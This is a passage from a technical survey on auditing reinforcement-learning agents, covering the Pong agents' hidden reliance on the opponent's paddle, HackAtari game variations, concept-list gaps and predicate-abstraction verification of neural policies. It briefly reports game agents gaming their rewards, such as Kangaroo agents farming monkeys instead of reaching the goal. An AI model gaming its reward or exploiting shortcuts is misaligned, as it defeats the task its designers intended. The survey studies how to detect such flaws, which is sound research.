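Delfosse and colleagues fixed the flaw by removing the opponent from the list of objects the SCoBots receive. The resulting agents could play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy, and won points with steep shots that are hard for the opponent to catch. They averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the flawed agents. This difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the score can't be used to identify which agents have the flaw.

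For a pixel agent, the same edit would change only the description. The following table shows what this means for an audit. Its second row is an inference, because Delfosse and colleagues extracted no trees from pixel agents.

| | Opponent in the vocabulary | Opponent left out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the vocabulary | The agent can rely on the opponent, and the tree can show it | The agent cannot rely on the opponent |
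| Agent trained on pixels | The agent can rely on the opponent, and the tree can show it | The agent can still rely on the opponent, but the tree cannot show it |

The tree for a pixel agent might not show the flaw even if the vocabulary includes the opponent's paddle. The fitting algorithm picks the test that best matches the agent's actions, and when two tests are this similar, the wrong one may match better in a small sample.

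The researchers found a second repair by accident while trying to speed up learning in Pong. An agent that moves at random needs about 2,200 steps to score its first point, and an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball cut this to about 820. They then noticed that agents trained with the extra reward did not rely on the opponent. This repair has an advantage for audits if the opponent stays in the vocabulary, because a tree is evidence that the agent ignores the opponent's position only if it could have tested that position and didn't, and even then it is only some evidence.

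Extra rewards can also teach unwanted behavior. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to keep it moving.

Some flaws are visible just from watching the agent play, without an extracted program. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to stay there and punch. The Pong flaw is harder to notice because in ordinary Pong the agent does what a good player would do.

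### Relations and mazes

The vocabulary listed the opponent as an object and also included the vertical distance between the paddles as a ready-made relation. Without that relation, the flaw would probably not have been readable. Delfosse and colleagues measured how much such relations matter by removing all of them, leaving the agents only the properties of single objects. This significantly affected the neural agents' score in one game out of nine, Seaquest, while the trees got worse in six. Unlike a network, a tree that tests one feature at a time can't calculate the difference between two coordinates itself.

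The researchers briefly note that a lack of explicit relations can make agents harder to interpret, which matters for audits. If the tree had the heights of both paddles but not the distance between them, it would need the staircase of splits described earlier, and a reader could easily miss the pattern. SCoBots allow users to switch off that distance, and someone who did so only to simplify the description of a finished agent would remove the test that revealed the flaw.

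The researchers also acknowledge that their concepts don't cover mazes such as the one in Ms. Pac-Man, where straight-line distance is a poor measure of how far the player has to walk. They propose adding concepts for mazes and platforms, and perhaps a path-finding method. The missing maze concepts are a large gap for anyone auditing a pixel agent. When Blüml and colleagues changed the Ms. Pac-Man maze, the PPO agent's score fell from 7,225 to 357. The agent's play evidently depended on the layout, but a tree over ghosts, pellets and distances has no predicate for walls.

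### Testing agents on easier games

NoEnemy and LazyEnemy belong to HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games that Blüml and colleagues used to run intervention tests on a larger scale. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari alters each game by overwriting its memory while it runs. For LazyEnemy, the researchers located the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari returns the opponent's paddle to the height it had a moment before.

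The paper is inconsistent about the size of the collection, giving "more than 224" variations in one place and "over 200" in another. It also gives both 30 and 32 as the number of variations used to test agents. Its detailed list has 32, across 17 games.

Most of the variations make the game easier. Earlier studies had tested agents on harder versions, but an agent may fail those only because they are harder. If an agent fails an easier version, its success in the original game probably depended on something that the change removed. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. One variation stops all the cars, yet the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8.

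To check that the variations are easier, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games. (They give the number of participants as 128 in the study description and 134 in the results.) Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. On average, people did better on the variation in 13 games, including LazyEnemy in Pong. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars but also raises the reward for a robbery. They did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze is new, though their performance dropped less than that of any pixel agent.

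All types of agent lost a large part of their score over the full set of variations. SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall and less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. IMPALA agents lost more but still scored above human experts on average. Agents that receive objects instead of pixels were mostly unaffected by new colours, but many still failed when the rules of movement changed. A policy that people can read evidently doesn't stop an agent from learning shortcuts.

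Some of these tests revealed dependencies that an extracted tree would have missed. In Boxing, colouring the player's own boxer red reduced the DQN agent's score from 92 to −2 and the PPO agent's from 99 to −1. When Delfosse and colleagues pruned the vocabulary by hand, they removed colour in all nine games, including Boxing, because they considered it unimportant. Their own agents therefore could not depend on colour. A tree extracted from one of these pixel agents with the same vocabulary would have described competent play but not its dependence on colour.

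In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields three pixels to the right reduced the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475. A better vocabulary would not have helped here either. The shields' position never varies in logs of ordinary games, so testing it would not improve a tree's fit. These two conclusions about trees are inferences, because Blüml and colleagues did not extract any programs from pixel agents.

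### Who thinks of the change

An intervention test needs no program or predicate, but someone has to think of what to change. Researchers had been training agents on Atari games for about a decade before Delfosse and colleagues reported the flaw in Pong agents, and anyone could have tried hiding the opponent earlier. Delfosse and colleagues tried it because the opponent's paddle appeared in the tree.

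A person who leaves a quantity out of the vocabulary because it seems irrelevant is also unlikely to change it in a test. Testers can reduce this problem by working systematically through a list of changes, such as hiding, freezing and recolouring every object on the screen in turn. In Pong, which has two paddles, a ball and a score display, this would take a few hours and would have exposed the flaw. A real warehouse has no complete list of things to change, and testers might not think to include the red floor tile.

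A drop in the score also doesn't identify its cause. One variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so the player can walk to the top floor undisturbed, yet the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The empty screen may have disrupted the agent's play, or the agent may have learned to earn points only by punching monkeys. The score alone can't settle this, but a recording or an extracted tree might. In Pong, the tree suggested that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, and the test confirmed that removing the paddle made a difference.

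Blüml and colleagues warn that if HackAtari, their collection of game variations, becomes a popular benchmark, developers may tune agents to those variations, and passing the tests would then mean less.

### Whether the agent needs symbols

SCoBots avoid the flaw when a person removes the opponent from a list of named objects. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that no such list is necessary. Their method, OCCAM, blacks out everything on the screen except the objects and passes the result to an ordinary image-processing network. Of the four kinds of mask they tried, object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace every object with a white rectangle, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate picture. They compared these with the ordinary screen and with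 a list of numbers describing the objects, such as their positions. All six agents, one for each input, scored the maximum of 21 in ordinary Pong.

| Input | LazyEnemy | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | −4 | – |
| Object masks | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 11 | 21 |
| Class masks | 8 | 21 |
| Planes | 12 | 21 |
| List of numbers | −21 | −21 |

The agent that received explicit numbers did worst, so describing the world as objects doesn't protect an agent from this shortcut, even if it helps people find it. The agents with masks could see the opponent's paddle but returned the ball well without relying on it. The researchers' explanation is that the network mainly combines neighbouring parts of an image, and the ball comes close to the agent's paddle while the opponent never does. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with the ordinary screen had the same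 type of network and lost about 25 points in LazyEnemy.

The LazyEnemy scores in this table are also less certain than they look, with an uncertainty range of −2 to 20 for binary masks. The test conditions also differed between studies. In the HackAtari study, the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which keeps an agent from succeeding with a memorized sequence of moves. The masking study turned this off. Both studies took their C51 agents from the same public collection. C51 went from 5 points in ordinary Pong to −13 in LazyEnemy with random repeats, and from 21 to 18 without them. The difference in settings is the most likely reason that one drop was so much larger. An auditor who tested C51 only without random repeats would have concluded that it doesn't depend on the opponent.

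Blüml and colleagues say their result contradicts Delfosse and colleagues, to whom they attribute the claim that fixing the Pong flaw requires symbols. But Delfosse and colleagues had also fixed it with the extra reward, and they emphasize that readable agents help people *discover* such flaws. The masking study doesn't test that. A network that takes masked pictures as input is as hard to read as any other, and Blüml and colleagues knew which variations of Pong to try because the SCoBot tree had already revealed the problem.

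Masks can also introduce a new dependency. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a winding river and must not hit the banks. The object masks remove the river from the picture, yet the agent with masks scored as well as the agent with the ordinary screen (7,939 compared with 7,849). When the researchers straightened the river, the ordinary agent still scored 6,689, but the agent with masks scored only 2,904. It had apparently learned the usual course of the river, probably by using the visible objects as landmarks. Although a Pong agent can return the ball without seeing the opponent, a River Raid agent needs to know where the banks are and has to find a substitute if it can't see them.

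## Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban: detecting that a concept list is incomplete

In Pong, the vocabulary happened to include the opponent's paddle. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020; revised 2022) presents a method that can warn an auditor when the relevant quantity is missing. Users supply a list of concepts (yes-or-no predicates) and ask why the agent follows one plan instead of another. The method either answers with concepts from the list or reports that the list is incomplete.

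The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs through rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. The agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why it doesn't walk left instead. It can't, because "move left" has a *precondition*, something that must be true for the action to work, of "no skull on the left". Another user might suggest attacking the skull, an action the researchers added for illustration. This would work, but attacking costs at least 500 when there is a skull on the left.

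The method therefore learns the preconditions and costs of actions, which are facts about the game. It doesn't learn the agent's policy or produce a program that describes it. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model of the game, and they warn that the explanations could otherwise lead people to trust the agent too much. Detecting an incomplete concept list still matters for program extraction, because the search used to do so needs only a set of states, the concepts present in each, and a yes-or-no outcome. In the paper, the outcome is whether an action works. An auditor could instead use whether the agent *takes* the action, although the researchers don't suggest this.

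### Striking out concepts

For each concept, the researchers train a classifier to detect whether the concept is present in a state. The search for a missing precondition then works as follows.

1. Take the state in which the action failed and list the concepts that are absent there.
2. Sample other states by random walks that start from the agent's plan or the user's plan.
3. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, strike out every listed concept that is absent there. An action can't require something that was missing when it worked.
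4. If no concept is left, report that the concept list is incomplete. If the sampling budget runs out first, return a remaining concept as the missing precondition.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one of the researchers' variants, pushing works only while a switch is on. As an invented example, suppose the switch is off, a push fails, and none of the three concepts on the user's list is about the switch.

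| State | Wall on the left | Box beside target | Free cell above | Concepts not struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push fails | no | no | no | all three |
| Push works (1) | yes | no | yes | wall on the left, free cell above |
| Push works (2) | no | yes | yes | free cell above |
| Push works (3) | yes | no | no | none |

The third successful push removes the last concept, and the alarm correctly sounds. Suppose instead that the third sampled state, and every later one, happens to have a free cell above the player. The search then never removes "free cell above" and returns it as the explanation. The user reads that the player can't push a box without a free cell above, and no alarm sounds.

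The risk depends on how common the irrelevant concept is. If it is true in a share p of the states where the action works, it remains a candidate after n independent samples with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9, this is 35% after ten samples and practically zero after 100. A concept that is true in 99.95% of these states remains a candidate after 500 samples with a probability of 78%. Concepts this common are easy to find because the researchers add the negation of every concept to the list. If the failing state contains something rare, its negation is false there but true almost everywhere else, so the search rarely eliminates it.

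A second search handles user plans that work but cost more than the agent's. For an action and a set of concepts, it takes the lowest cost observed in any sampled state where all those concepts are true. It starts with one concept per step of the user's plan and allows more until these lowest costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. If the whole list isn't enough, this search also reports that the list is incomplete. In another Sokoban variant, a push costs 1 with the switch on and 10 with it off. Without the concept "switch on", both kinds of push fall into the same cell. Once the samples include a push that costs 1, the lowest cost for that cell is 1, and the search can't explain why the user's plan costs more.

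### What an empty list proves

Within-cell disagreement always triggers the alarm if the samples include a state where the action works and every concept has the same value as in the failing state, because that state alone empties the list. The alarm can also go off without such disagreement. In the table above, no successful push has the same values as the failed one, and the rule "a push works if there is a wall on the left or the box is beside the target" fits all four states. The search can't return this rule because it assumes that an action's preconditions are joined by "and". An empty list can therefore mean that the grammar is too narrow, even if the vocabulary is complete.

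Sreedharan and colleagues suggest adding compound concepts such as "A or B", which a computer can generate without further work by the user. If the list contained every such combination, the alarm would sound only for within-cell disagreement. To see why, join all the concepts absent from the failing state with "or". The resulting compound is false in the failing state's cell and true in every other cell, so only a success in that same cell can strike it out. However, a list of 18 concepts and their negations allows 262,143 "or" combinations that are false in the failing state, and many will fit the samples by chance. The alarm would be more reliable when it sounds, but the search would return more false explanations. (The paper doesn't discuss this tradeoff.)

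Faulty classifiers can also empty the list of candidate preconditions. In some of the Montezuma experiments, a classifier failed to detect the true precondition in a state where the action worked, so the search removed that precondition. The list ended up empty, which wrongly indicated that a concept was missing. The researchers therefore switched to a version that lowers a concept's probability when it seems absent and removes it only when the probability falls below 1%.

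The alarm also depends on someone asking about the right case. A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), describes a version that learns the preconditions and effects of every action. Under their assumptions, any plan that works in the game also works in the learned model. If a user proposes a plan that fails in the game but works in the model, some concept must be missing, but the gap goes unnoticed until someone proposes such a plan. An auditor who has never seen the warehouse robot hit an obstacle would have no reason to ask why it didn't stop.

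### The experiments

For Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote ten concepts for each of two screens and chose four plans that fail. For Sokoban, they used the switch variants and one in which pushing a box from a pink cell has an action cost of 10 instead of 1. Thirteen graduate students supplied the Sokoban concepts by playing the games and then describing what they thought mattered for particular actions. They gave 25 concepts for the switch game and 38 for the pink-cell game, and the researchers kept 18 and 32, mainly those that occurred often enough in the game to train a classifier. Average classifier accuracy was 99.72% for Montezuma's Revenge and 99.46% and 99.34% for the two Sokoban games.

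The search found the correct precondition or cost every time, but the concept it needed was always on the list. The researchers had written the Montezuma concepts to cover the failures they tested, and the students had named the switch and the pink cells, which are easy to see on a small board. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test with the needed concept removed, which would have shown whether the method correctly warns that a concept is missing. The only such warnings the paper mentions are false ones caused by classifier errors.

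Such a test would be simple to run. One could delete "switch on" from the Sokoban list, repeat the search many times, and count how often the search reports that the list is incomplete and how often it returns a wrong concept. One would also have to delete every concept with a similar meaning, because the researchers found that many of the students' concepts were correlated and some described the same thing.

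Dropping concepts that rarely occur, though sensible for explaining how a push works, also creates a problem for audits. If red tiles were rare in the warehouse, this filter could remove the one concept the auditor needs, even after a user had thought of it.

The researchers also ran user studies with other graduate students. In the first, 19 of 20 participants preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failing action. They rated the preferred explanation about 3.5 out of 5 for completeness. For explanations of costs, 16 of 20 participants preferred the concept-based version according to the paper's main table, but 14 did according to the appendix. Of these two results, only 16 out of 20 is statistically significant.

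In the second study, participants played the Sokoban variant in which pushing requires the switch. Whenever they broke this rule, they saw an explanation and had to start again. The 23 people who read the missing precondition took 44 seconds on average to solve the puzzle. The 25 who saw a saliency map, an importance map like those of the Pong agents, took 134 seconds, although the highlighted region always included the switch. Correct explanations in words evidently help, but the study can't show whether people would have noticed a wrong explanation, because all the explanations were correct.

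### Explanatory confidence

Sreedharan and colleagues attach a probability, which they call explanatory confidence, to each explanation for two reasons. First, concepts supplied by users can easily feed the users' confirmation biases, because people list what they already believe is important and the search then returns something from their list. Second, the classifiers make mistakes.

For a precondition, the calculation compares two hypotheses. If the concept is a precondition, it must be present in every state where the action works. If it is irrelevant, the researchers assume that it is as common in those states as anywhere else. Let p be the share of all states in which the concept is true. With perfect classifiers and a prior probability of one half, the confidence after n sampled states that all contain the concept is

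confidence = 1 / (1 + pⁿ).

Confidence in a concept that is true in half of all states reaches 99.9% after ten samples. It rises slowly for a very common concept, because the concept is likely to be present in all n successes by chance. The rarest concept in Montezuma's Revenge occurred in 0.05% of states, so its negation occurred in 99.95%. After 100 samples, the formula gives that negation a confidence of about 51%.

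The lowest confidence in the experiments was about 0.51, for a precondition that was almost always true. (The appendix gives a mean of 0.504 for the three plans on the first screen, which is inconsistent with a minimum of 0.511.) Confidence reached 0.86 for the plan on the other screen and exceeded 0.99 in both Sokoban games. The method is meant to withhold explanations whose confidence falls below a threshold that someone has to choose. A threshold of 0.9 would have withheld all four explanations for Montezuma's Revenge, even though they were correct.

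High confidence can also be misleading. Suppose an auditor adapts the search to the warehouse robot's policy and asks why the robot failed to stop at an obstacle near the loading bay. The list contains "obstacle ahead", "near loading bay" and their negations, so the concepts absent from this state are "no obstacle ahead" and "away from the loading bay". The search samples states in which the robot does stop. All of these have an obstacle ahead, which rules out "no obstacle ahead". "Away from the loading bay" is harder to rule out, because it is true in 1,975 of the 1,980 states where the robot stopped. If the auditor draws 500 of these states at random, the chance of missing all five exceptions is (1,975/1,980)⁵⁰⁰, or about 28%. If the sample misses them, the search returns "away from the loading bay" as the condition for stopping. That concept is true in 98.75% of all obstacle states, so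 its confidence is 1/(1 + 0.9875⁵⁰⁰), or 99.8%.

The explanation is wrong, but its confidence is high because the loading bay is a proxy predicate for the red floor. The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is equally common whether or not the action works, and this is false for a proxy.

Sreedharan and colleagues checked their assumptions on the Sokoban games. In the switch game, the share of states with an irrelevant concept differed by at most 0.018 between states where an action worked and all states. In the corresponding check for costs, the differences reached about 0.11. For the pink-cell game, they left out every concept related to pink cells because these correlate strongly with the true cause. Those concepts are the most likely to act as proxies, so the check excluded the cases where the assumption was most likely to fail.

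Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) describe a similar danger in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. A machine interpreting human demonstrations or feedback may settle on a hypothesis that uses the concepts it already has instead of detecting that one is missing. They expect most concept lists to be incomplete, and suggest that a system should always keep some uncertainty about what it has learned.

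### Asking people for the missing concept

Once the concept list is found to be incomplete, someone has to supply a new concept. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing the user two states, one in which the action failed and one in which it worked, and asking for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second. The user then sees more states in which the action worked, and has to pick a different concept if the first is missing from any of them. To make the comparison easier, the successful states should resemble the failing one, and a saliency map can highlight the regions that matter to the agent. The book reports no test of this procedure.

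The same idea applies to comparing the warehouse robot's collisions with its stops near the loading bay. Many things differ at once in real recordings, so a saliency map made from the robot's network might help by highlighting the tile.

The procedure works for concepts that the user knows but forgot to list. If the user doesn't have the concept at all, the machine would have to teach it, and the book's authors know of no sufficiently general method for that. Concepts that depend on the past are also difficult, because two still images can't show that the robot crossed a red tile two seconds ago. The 2020 paper suggests learning such concepts from sequences of states and actions, so the user would presumably have to compare recordings instead of images.

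### PRESCA

To add a concept to a vocabulary, the software needs a way to recognize it in a state as well as a name for it. Learning to recognize a concept usually takes labelled examples, and if the concept is rare, most randomly chosen states are negative examples. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) reduce the number of labels needed with a system called PRESCA (Preference Specification through Concept Acquisition), described in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*. They designed it for people who want to tell an agent what to avoid, and do not discuss audits.

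One test used a simplified Minecraft world on a seven-by-seven grid, where an agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can build one from planks, or fetch a broken ladder from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the vocabulary has no concept for "in storage area". It does include "has broken ladder", and the user knows that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder.

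PRESCA uses this causal link to find examples. The agent moves at random until "has broken ladder" changes from false to true, and the state just before the change must lie in the storage area. Short random walks from that state produce more states that are probably in the storage area, and states from elsewhere are probably outside it. The user labels these states, and PRESCA trains a classifier on the labels. The agent then receives a penalty whenever the classifier detects the storage area.

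The link may also be indirect. If the vocabulary contains only "has ladder", PRESCA first has to learn "has broken ladder" as an intermediate concept. To reduce the number of labels the user has to give, it asks the user to draw a box around the intermediate concept in an image, then automatically labels other images by whether they contain a similar patch. These labels are less accurate than the user's, but the intermediate classifier only has to be good enough to find examples of the next concept. If too many of those examples are wrong, PRESCA goes back to asking the user for labels.

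| Intermediate concepts | Label queries with PRESCA | Label queries without the image patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 303 | – |
| 1 | 381 (and 15 boxes) | 527 |
| 2 | 382 (and 30 boxes) | 689 |

The resulting agents delivered the ladder on all ten maps and always avoided the storage area. An agent trained without the preference always entered the area, because the researchers had added a reward for picking up the broken ladder.

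The results show that the image patches save labels, but not how many the causal link saves, since Soni and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen states. The causal link probably saves many, though. The researchers wanted 100 positive examples, and if the storage area made up 5% of all states, finding that many by random selection would take about 2,000 queries. The "user" was a program that always answered correctly and drew its boxes around the agent. Real people would make mistakes, and answering several hundred questions per concept would be a lot of work for them.

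An auditor who suspects that floor color matters could use the same idea. "Collision" is a known concept, so the states just before collisions are good places to look for examples of "floor tile is red". But PRESCA assumes that the user can already name the missing concept and say what it leads to, which is the hard part of the warehouse audit.

### Later work on missing concepts

PRESCA doesn't seem to have a direct successor, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the problem. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reduces labelling effort by estimating which concept label would be most informative and asking people for that one. Its concepts are qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and correctness. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues have people give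 a reason for each preference in ordinary words, such as "avoids collisions". The reason helps keep the learned reward from depending on features that merely happened to accompany the preferred behaviour. Neither approach would reveal a concept that nobody had thought of.

In robot planning, researchers increasingly have a model propose new predicates. *TANDEM* (2026) uses a vision-language model to add predicates, such as "the box is open", that a plan needs but the existing vocabulary lacks. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) derives candidates from a robot's failures and keeps those that most improve its planning. This is close to detecting a missing predicate and then adding it, with no user involved. However, a predicate that helps a robot plan may not help describe an agent's mistakes.

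*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes software that checks for missing concepts. It generates more if no concept is active for a label or if two labels have the same active concepts. For an agent, the labels would be its actions. This check would probably miss the warehouse flaw because it compares whole labels. "Stop" goes with "obstacle ahead" and "drive" with its absence, so the two actions look distinct despite the 20 collisions.

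*Measuring What Matters* (2026) comes closer to the removal test that Sreedharan and colleagues did not run. It studies concept bottleneck models, which first detect a list of concepts in an image and then compute their answer from them. In a benchmark with pictures of robots, the researchers know that the concept list omits the shape of the robots' feet. Three of the models can bypass the list and use other information from the image, so they could in principle make up for the gap. None of them did better than an ordinary network, even when the researchers corrected all the listed concepts. One model encoded the shape of the feet but made little use of it.

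Other researchers accept that the list will have gaps. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that concept lists are typically incomplete in real datasets and argues that models need access to information beyond the listed concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a separate channel for this information, which improves predictions when concepts are missing. An audit that used such a channel could miss a flaw encoded there, because a person reading the concepts would not see it. But if a model imitates an agent clearly better with the channel than without it, the list is probably missing something that the agent uses.

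## Verifying neural policies by adding predicates when a check fails

An auditor with an incomplete list of predicates usually has to ask a person for the missing one. In formal verification, which aims to prove that a system never reaches a forbidden state, software can often compute a missing predicate itself. It starts with few or no predicates, tries to prove safety, and uses each failed attempt to find new ones.

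Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied predicate abstraction to neural network policies but still chose the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice. Both methods verify the network itself, not an extracted program that might imitate it incorrectly.

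### Keeping every action the policy can take

The method needs a model of the environment. A state is a list of whole numbers, each within a fixed range, and for every action the model specifies when it is possible and how it changes the numbers. The user writes down a start condition and an unsafe condition. Predicates are linear comparisons such as x = 7 or x ≤ y, and they divide the states into cells. The software then draws a transition for action a from cell A to cell B whenever

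there is a state s in A with π(s) = a, and a can lead from s to a state in B.

One state that the policy moves from one cell to another is enough to connect the two cells in the diagram. This diagram, called a *policy predicate abstraction*, is an *over-approximation*: it contains every run that the policy can produce, and usually some that it can't. If no path leads from a cell containing a start state to one containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe. A path between them doesn't prove the policy unsafe, because it may enter a cell at one state and leave it from another.

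The warehouse robot that ignores obstacles on red tiles shows how this method differs from program extraction. (The robot's network would have to receive numbers, including one for the floor colour, because the method uses the model's state variables as the network's inputs.) If "obstacle ahead" is the only predicate, the extracted program stops at every obstacle, but the abstraction has one transition for stopping and another for driving, which leads to a collision. The resulting alarm is justified if the robot can meet an obstacle on a red tile. If all the red tiles are in an area it can't enter, the missing predicate has caused a false alarm.

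A missing predicate can therefore cause a false alarm, but it can't make an unsafe policy look safe. It also doesn't matter how rare the red tiles are, because the software searches all the states in a cell instead of searching a log.

### How a solver decides whether to draw a transition

A cell may contain billions of states, so the software can't try them one by one. It passes the question to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that there are none. Vinzent and colleagues give a small example with two variables, x and y, that range from 0 to 5. The only predicate is x ≥ y. An action is possible when x ≥ y, and it reduces x by 1. To find out whether this action can lead from the cell where the predicate is true to the cell where it is false, the solver looks for numbers with

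x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, and x′ < y,

where x′ is the value of x after the action. One solution is x = y = 1, so the transition exists.

To include the policy in this query, the researchers add constraints that describe every neuron in the network and require the output for this action to be larger than every other output. Each neuron computes max(z, 0) for some weighted sum z, so the solver has to consider two cases per neuron. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases, although a solver can rule out most of them without checking each one.

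General-purpose solvers were too slow for this. Marabou, a solver made for neural networks, is faster but treats the variables as real numbers. If it finds no solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it returns something like x = 2.5, the software runs Marabou again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3, and repeats this until it finds a whole-number solution or rules them all out.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

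The 2023 procedure starts with no predicates, so all states are in one cell. It then repeats the following steps, a scheme known as *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*.

1. Search the abstraction for a path from a start cell to an unsafe cell. If there is none, report that the policy is safe.
2. Ask the solver whether the environment allows a real run with the same actions from the same start cell to an unsafe state, whatever the policy would do. If not, add the condition that failed as a predicate and return to step 1.
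3. If such a run exists, take one and pass its states to the network. If the network picks the required action every time, report that the policy is unsafe and return the run.
4. Otherwise, take the first state s in which the network picks a different action. The abstraction has this transition only because of some other state w in the same cell, where the network does pick the required action. Add predicates that separate s from w and return to step 1.

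Whenever the procedure adds a condition, it also adds the condition's weakest preconditions, which are what must be true one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on for the condition to hold.

In an invented example, a robot is d tiles from an obstacle, with d between 0 and 3, in a corridor whose floor is either grey or red. Driving reduces d by 1, and d = 0 is a collision. The network drives when d is 2 or 3. When d is 1, it stops on a grey floor and drives on a red one. The start condition is d = 3 on a grey floor, so the robot is safe.

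| Round | Path to a collision in the abstraction | Why it isn't a real run | New predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no steps, since all states share one cell | no start state is a collision | d ≤ 0 |
| 2 | drive | d is still 2 | d ≤ 1 |
| 3 | drive, drive | d is still 1 | d ≤ 2 |
| 4 | drive, drive, drive | the network stops at d = 1 | floor is red |
| 5 | none | – | – |

In round 2, the condition that fails is d ≤ 0 after one drive. It can hold only if d ≤ 1 holds before the drive, so d ≤ 1 becomes the new predicate. In round 4, the environment would allow three drives in a row, but the network stops in the state s, with d = 1 and a grey floor. The abstraction includes the third drive because the cell containing s also contains the state w, with d = 1 and a red floor. The two states differ only in floor colour, so colour becomes a predicate. In round 5, the cell for d = 1 on a grey floor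 has no transition for driving, and the proof succeeds.

If the start condition had allowed both colours, the procedure would have ended with a real run of three drives on a red floor. In either case, it finds the predicate that the auditor in the original example lacked.

Step 3 tests only one run, and another run with the same actions might be a real violation. Ruling that out immediately would require a query with a copy of the network for every step, which takes far more computation. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the procedure still reaches the right answer eventually, though their proof doesn't limit how long this takes. The proof works because every round separates at least two states that were in the same cell, and the number of states is finite.

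### Benchmarks and running times

The 2023 experiments used 27 policies for adapted planning puzzles, each a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain positions of the sliding tiles are unsafe. In Transport, a truck has to cross a bridge without exceeding its capacity. Moves in the first two puzzles may fail, and each failure raises a cost counter. Some policies, called "cost-aware", receive these counters as input.

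With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the procedure proved 14 policies safe and six unsafe, and didn't finish on the other seven. The table shows some of the runs. The figures in the last column come from an earlier version of the work, Vinzent and Hoffmann's *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022). Every predicate added in these puzzles has the form v ≥ c, for a variable v and a number c, so Vinzent and Hoffmann could compare the predicates used with all the possible ones.

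| Task | Neurons per layer | Result | Time | Rounds | Predicates | Share of possible predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | safe | 9 s | 10 | 19 | 10% |
| 4 blocks | 64 | safe | 82 s | 10 | 20 | 11% |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 64 | safe | 7.0 h | 10 | 29 | 16% |
| 6 blocks | 64 | safe | 1.6 h | 19 | 34 | 28% |
| 8 blocks | 16 | safe | 8.1 h | 32 | 64 | 44% |
| 8-puzzle | 64 | safe | 11.7 h | 66 | 128 | 93% |
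| Transport | 32 | unsafe | 64 s | 22 | 39 | 22% |

A tenth of the possible predicates was enough for the proof with four blocks. The 8-puzzle proof needed almost all of its possible predicates, so its abstraction was hardly simpler than the puzzle itself. The researchers put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions.

Adding predicates increases the computation required because n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ cells. Using too few also slows verification, since the solver must then reason about the network over a large range of inputs at once. In the 2022 experiments with hand-picked predicates, the running time was often lowest with an intermediate number of predicates.

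For comparison, the researchers translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general verification tool, and tried six of its algorithms. Some of these found the unsafe runs, and in three of the six cases they did so faster than the new procedure, but none proved any policy safe.

They also tried a cruder version of step 4 that separates s from all other states instead of only from w. It was faster on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, but solved three fewer in total. The order in which the software searches for unsafe paths mattered more. By default, it first explores cells whose predicate values are closest to those of an unsafe state, and without this rule it solved seven fewer policies.

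These proofs cover safety only. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 8-puzzle and Transport policies never reach their goal, including the 8-puzzle policies that were proved safe.

### Tree ensembles

The abstraction also works for policies that aren't neural networks, provided that some solver can answer the queries. Jain and colleagues used it to verify *tree ensembles*, policies that add up the outputs of several decision trees for each action and choose the action with the highest total. Their solver, Veritas, is made for such ensembles but accepts only a separate range for each variable, so it can't take a condition that relates two variables, such as y − x = 3.

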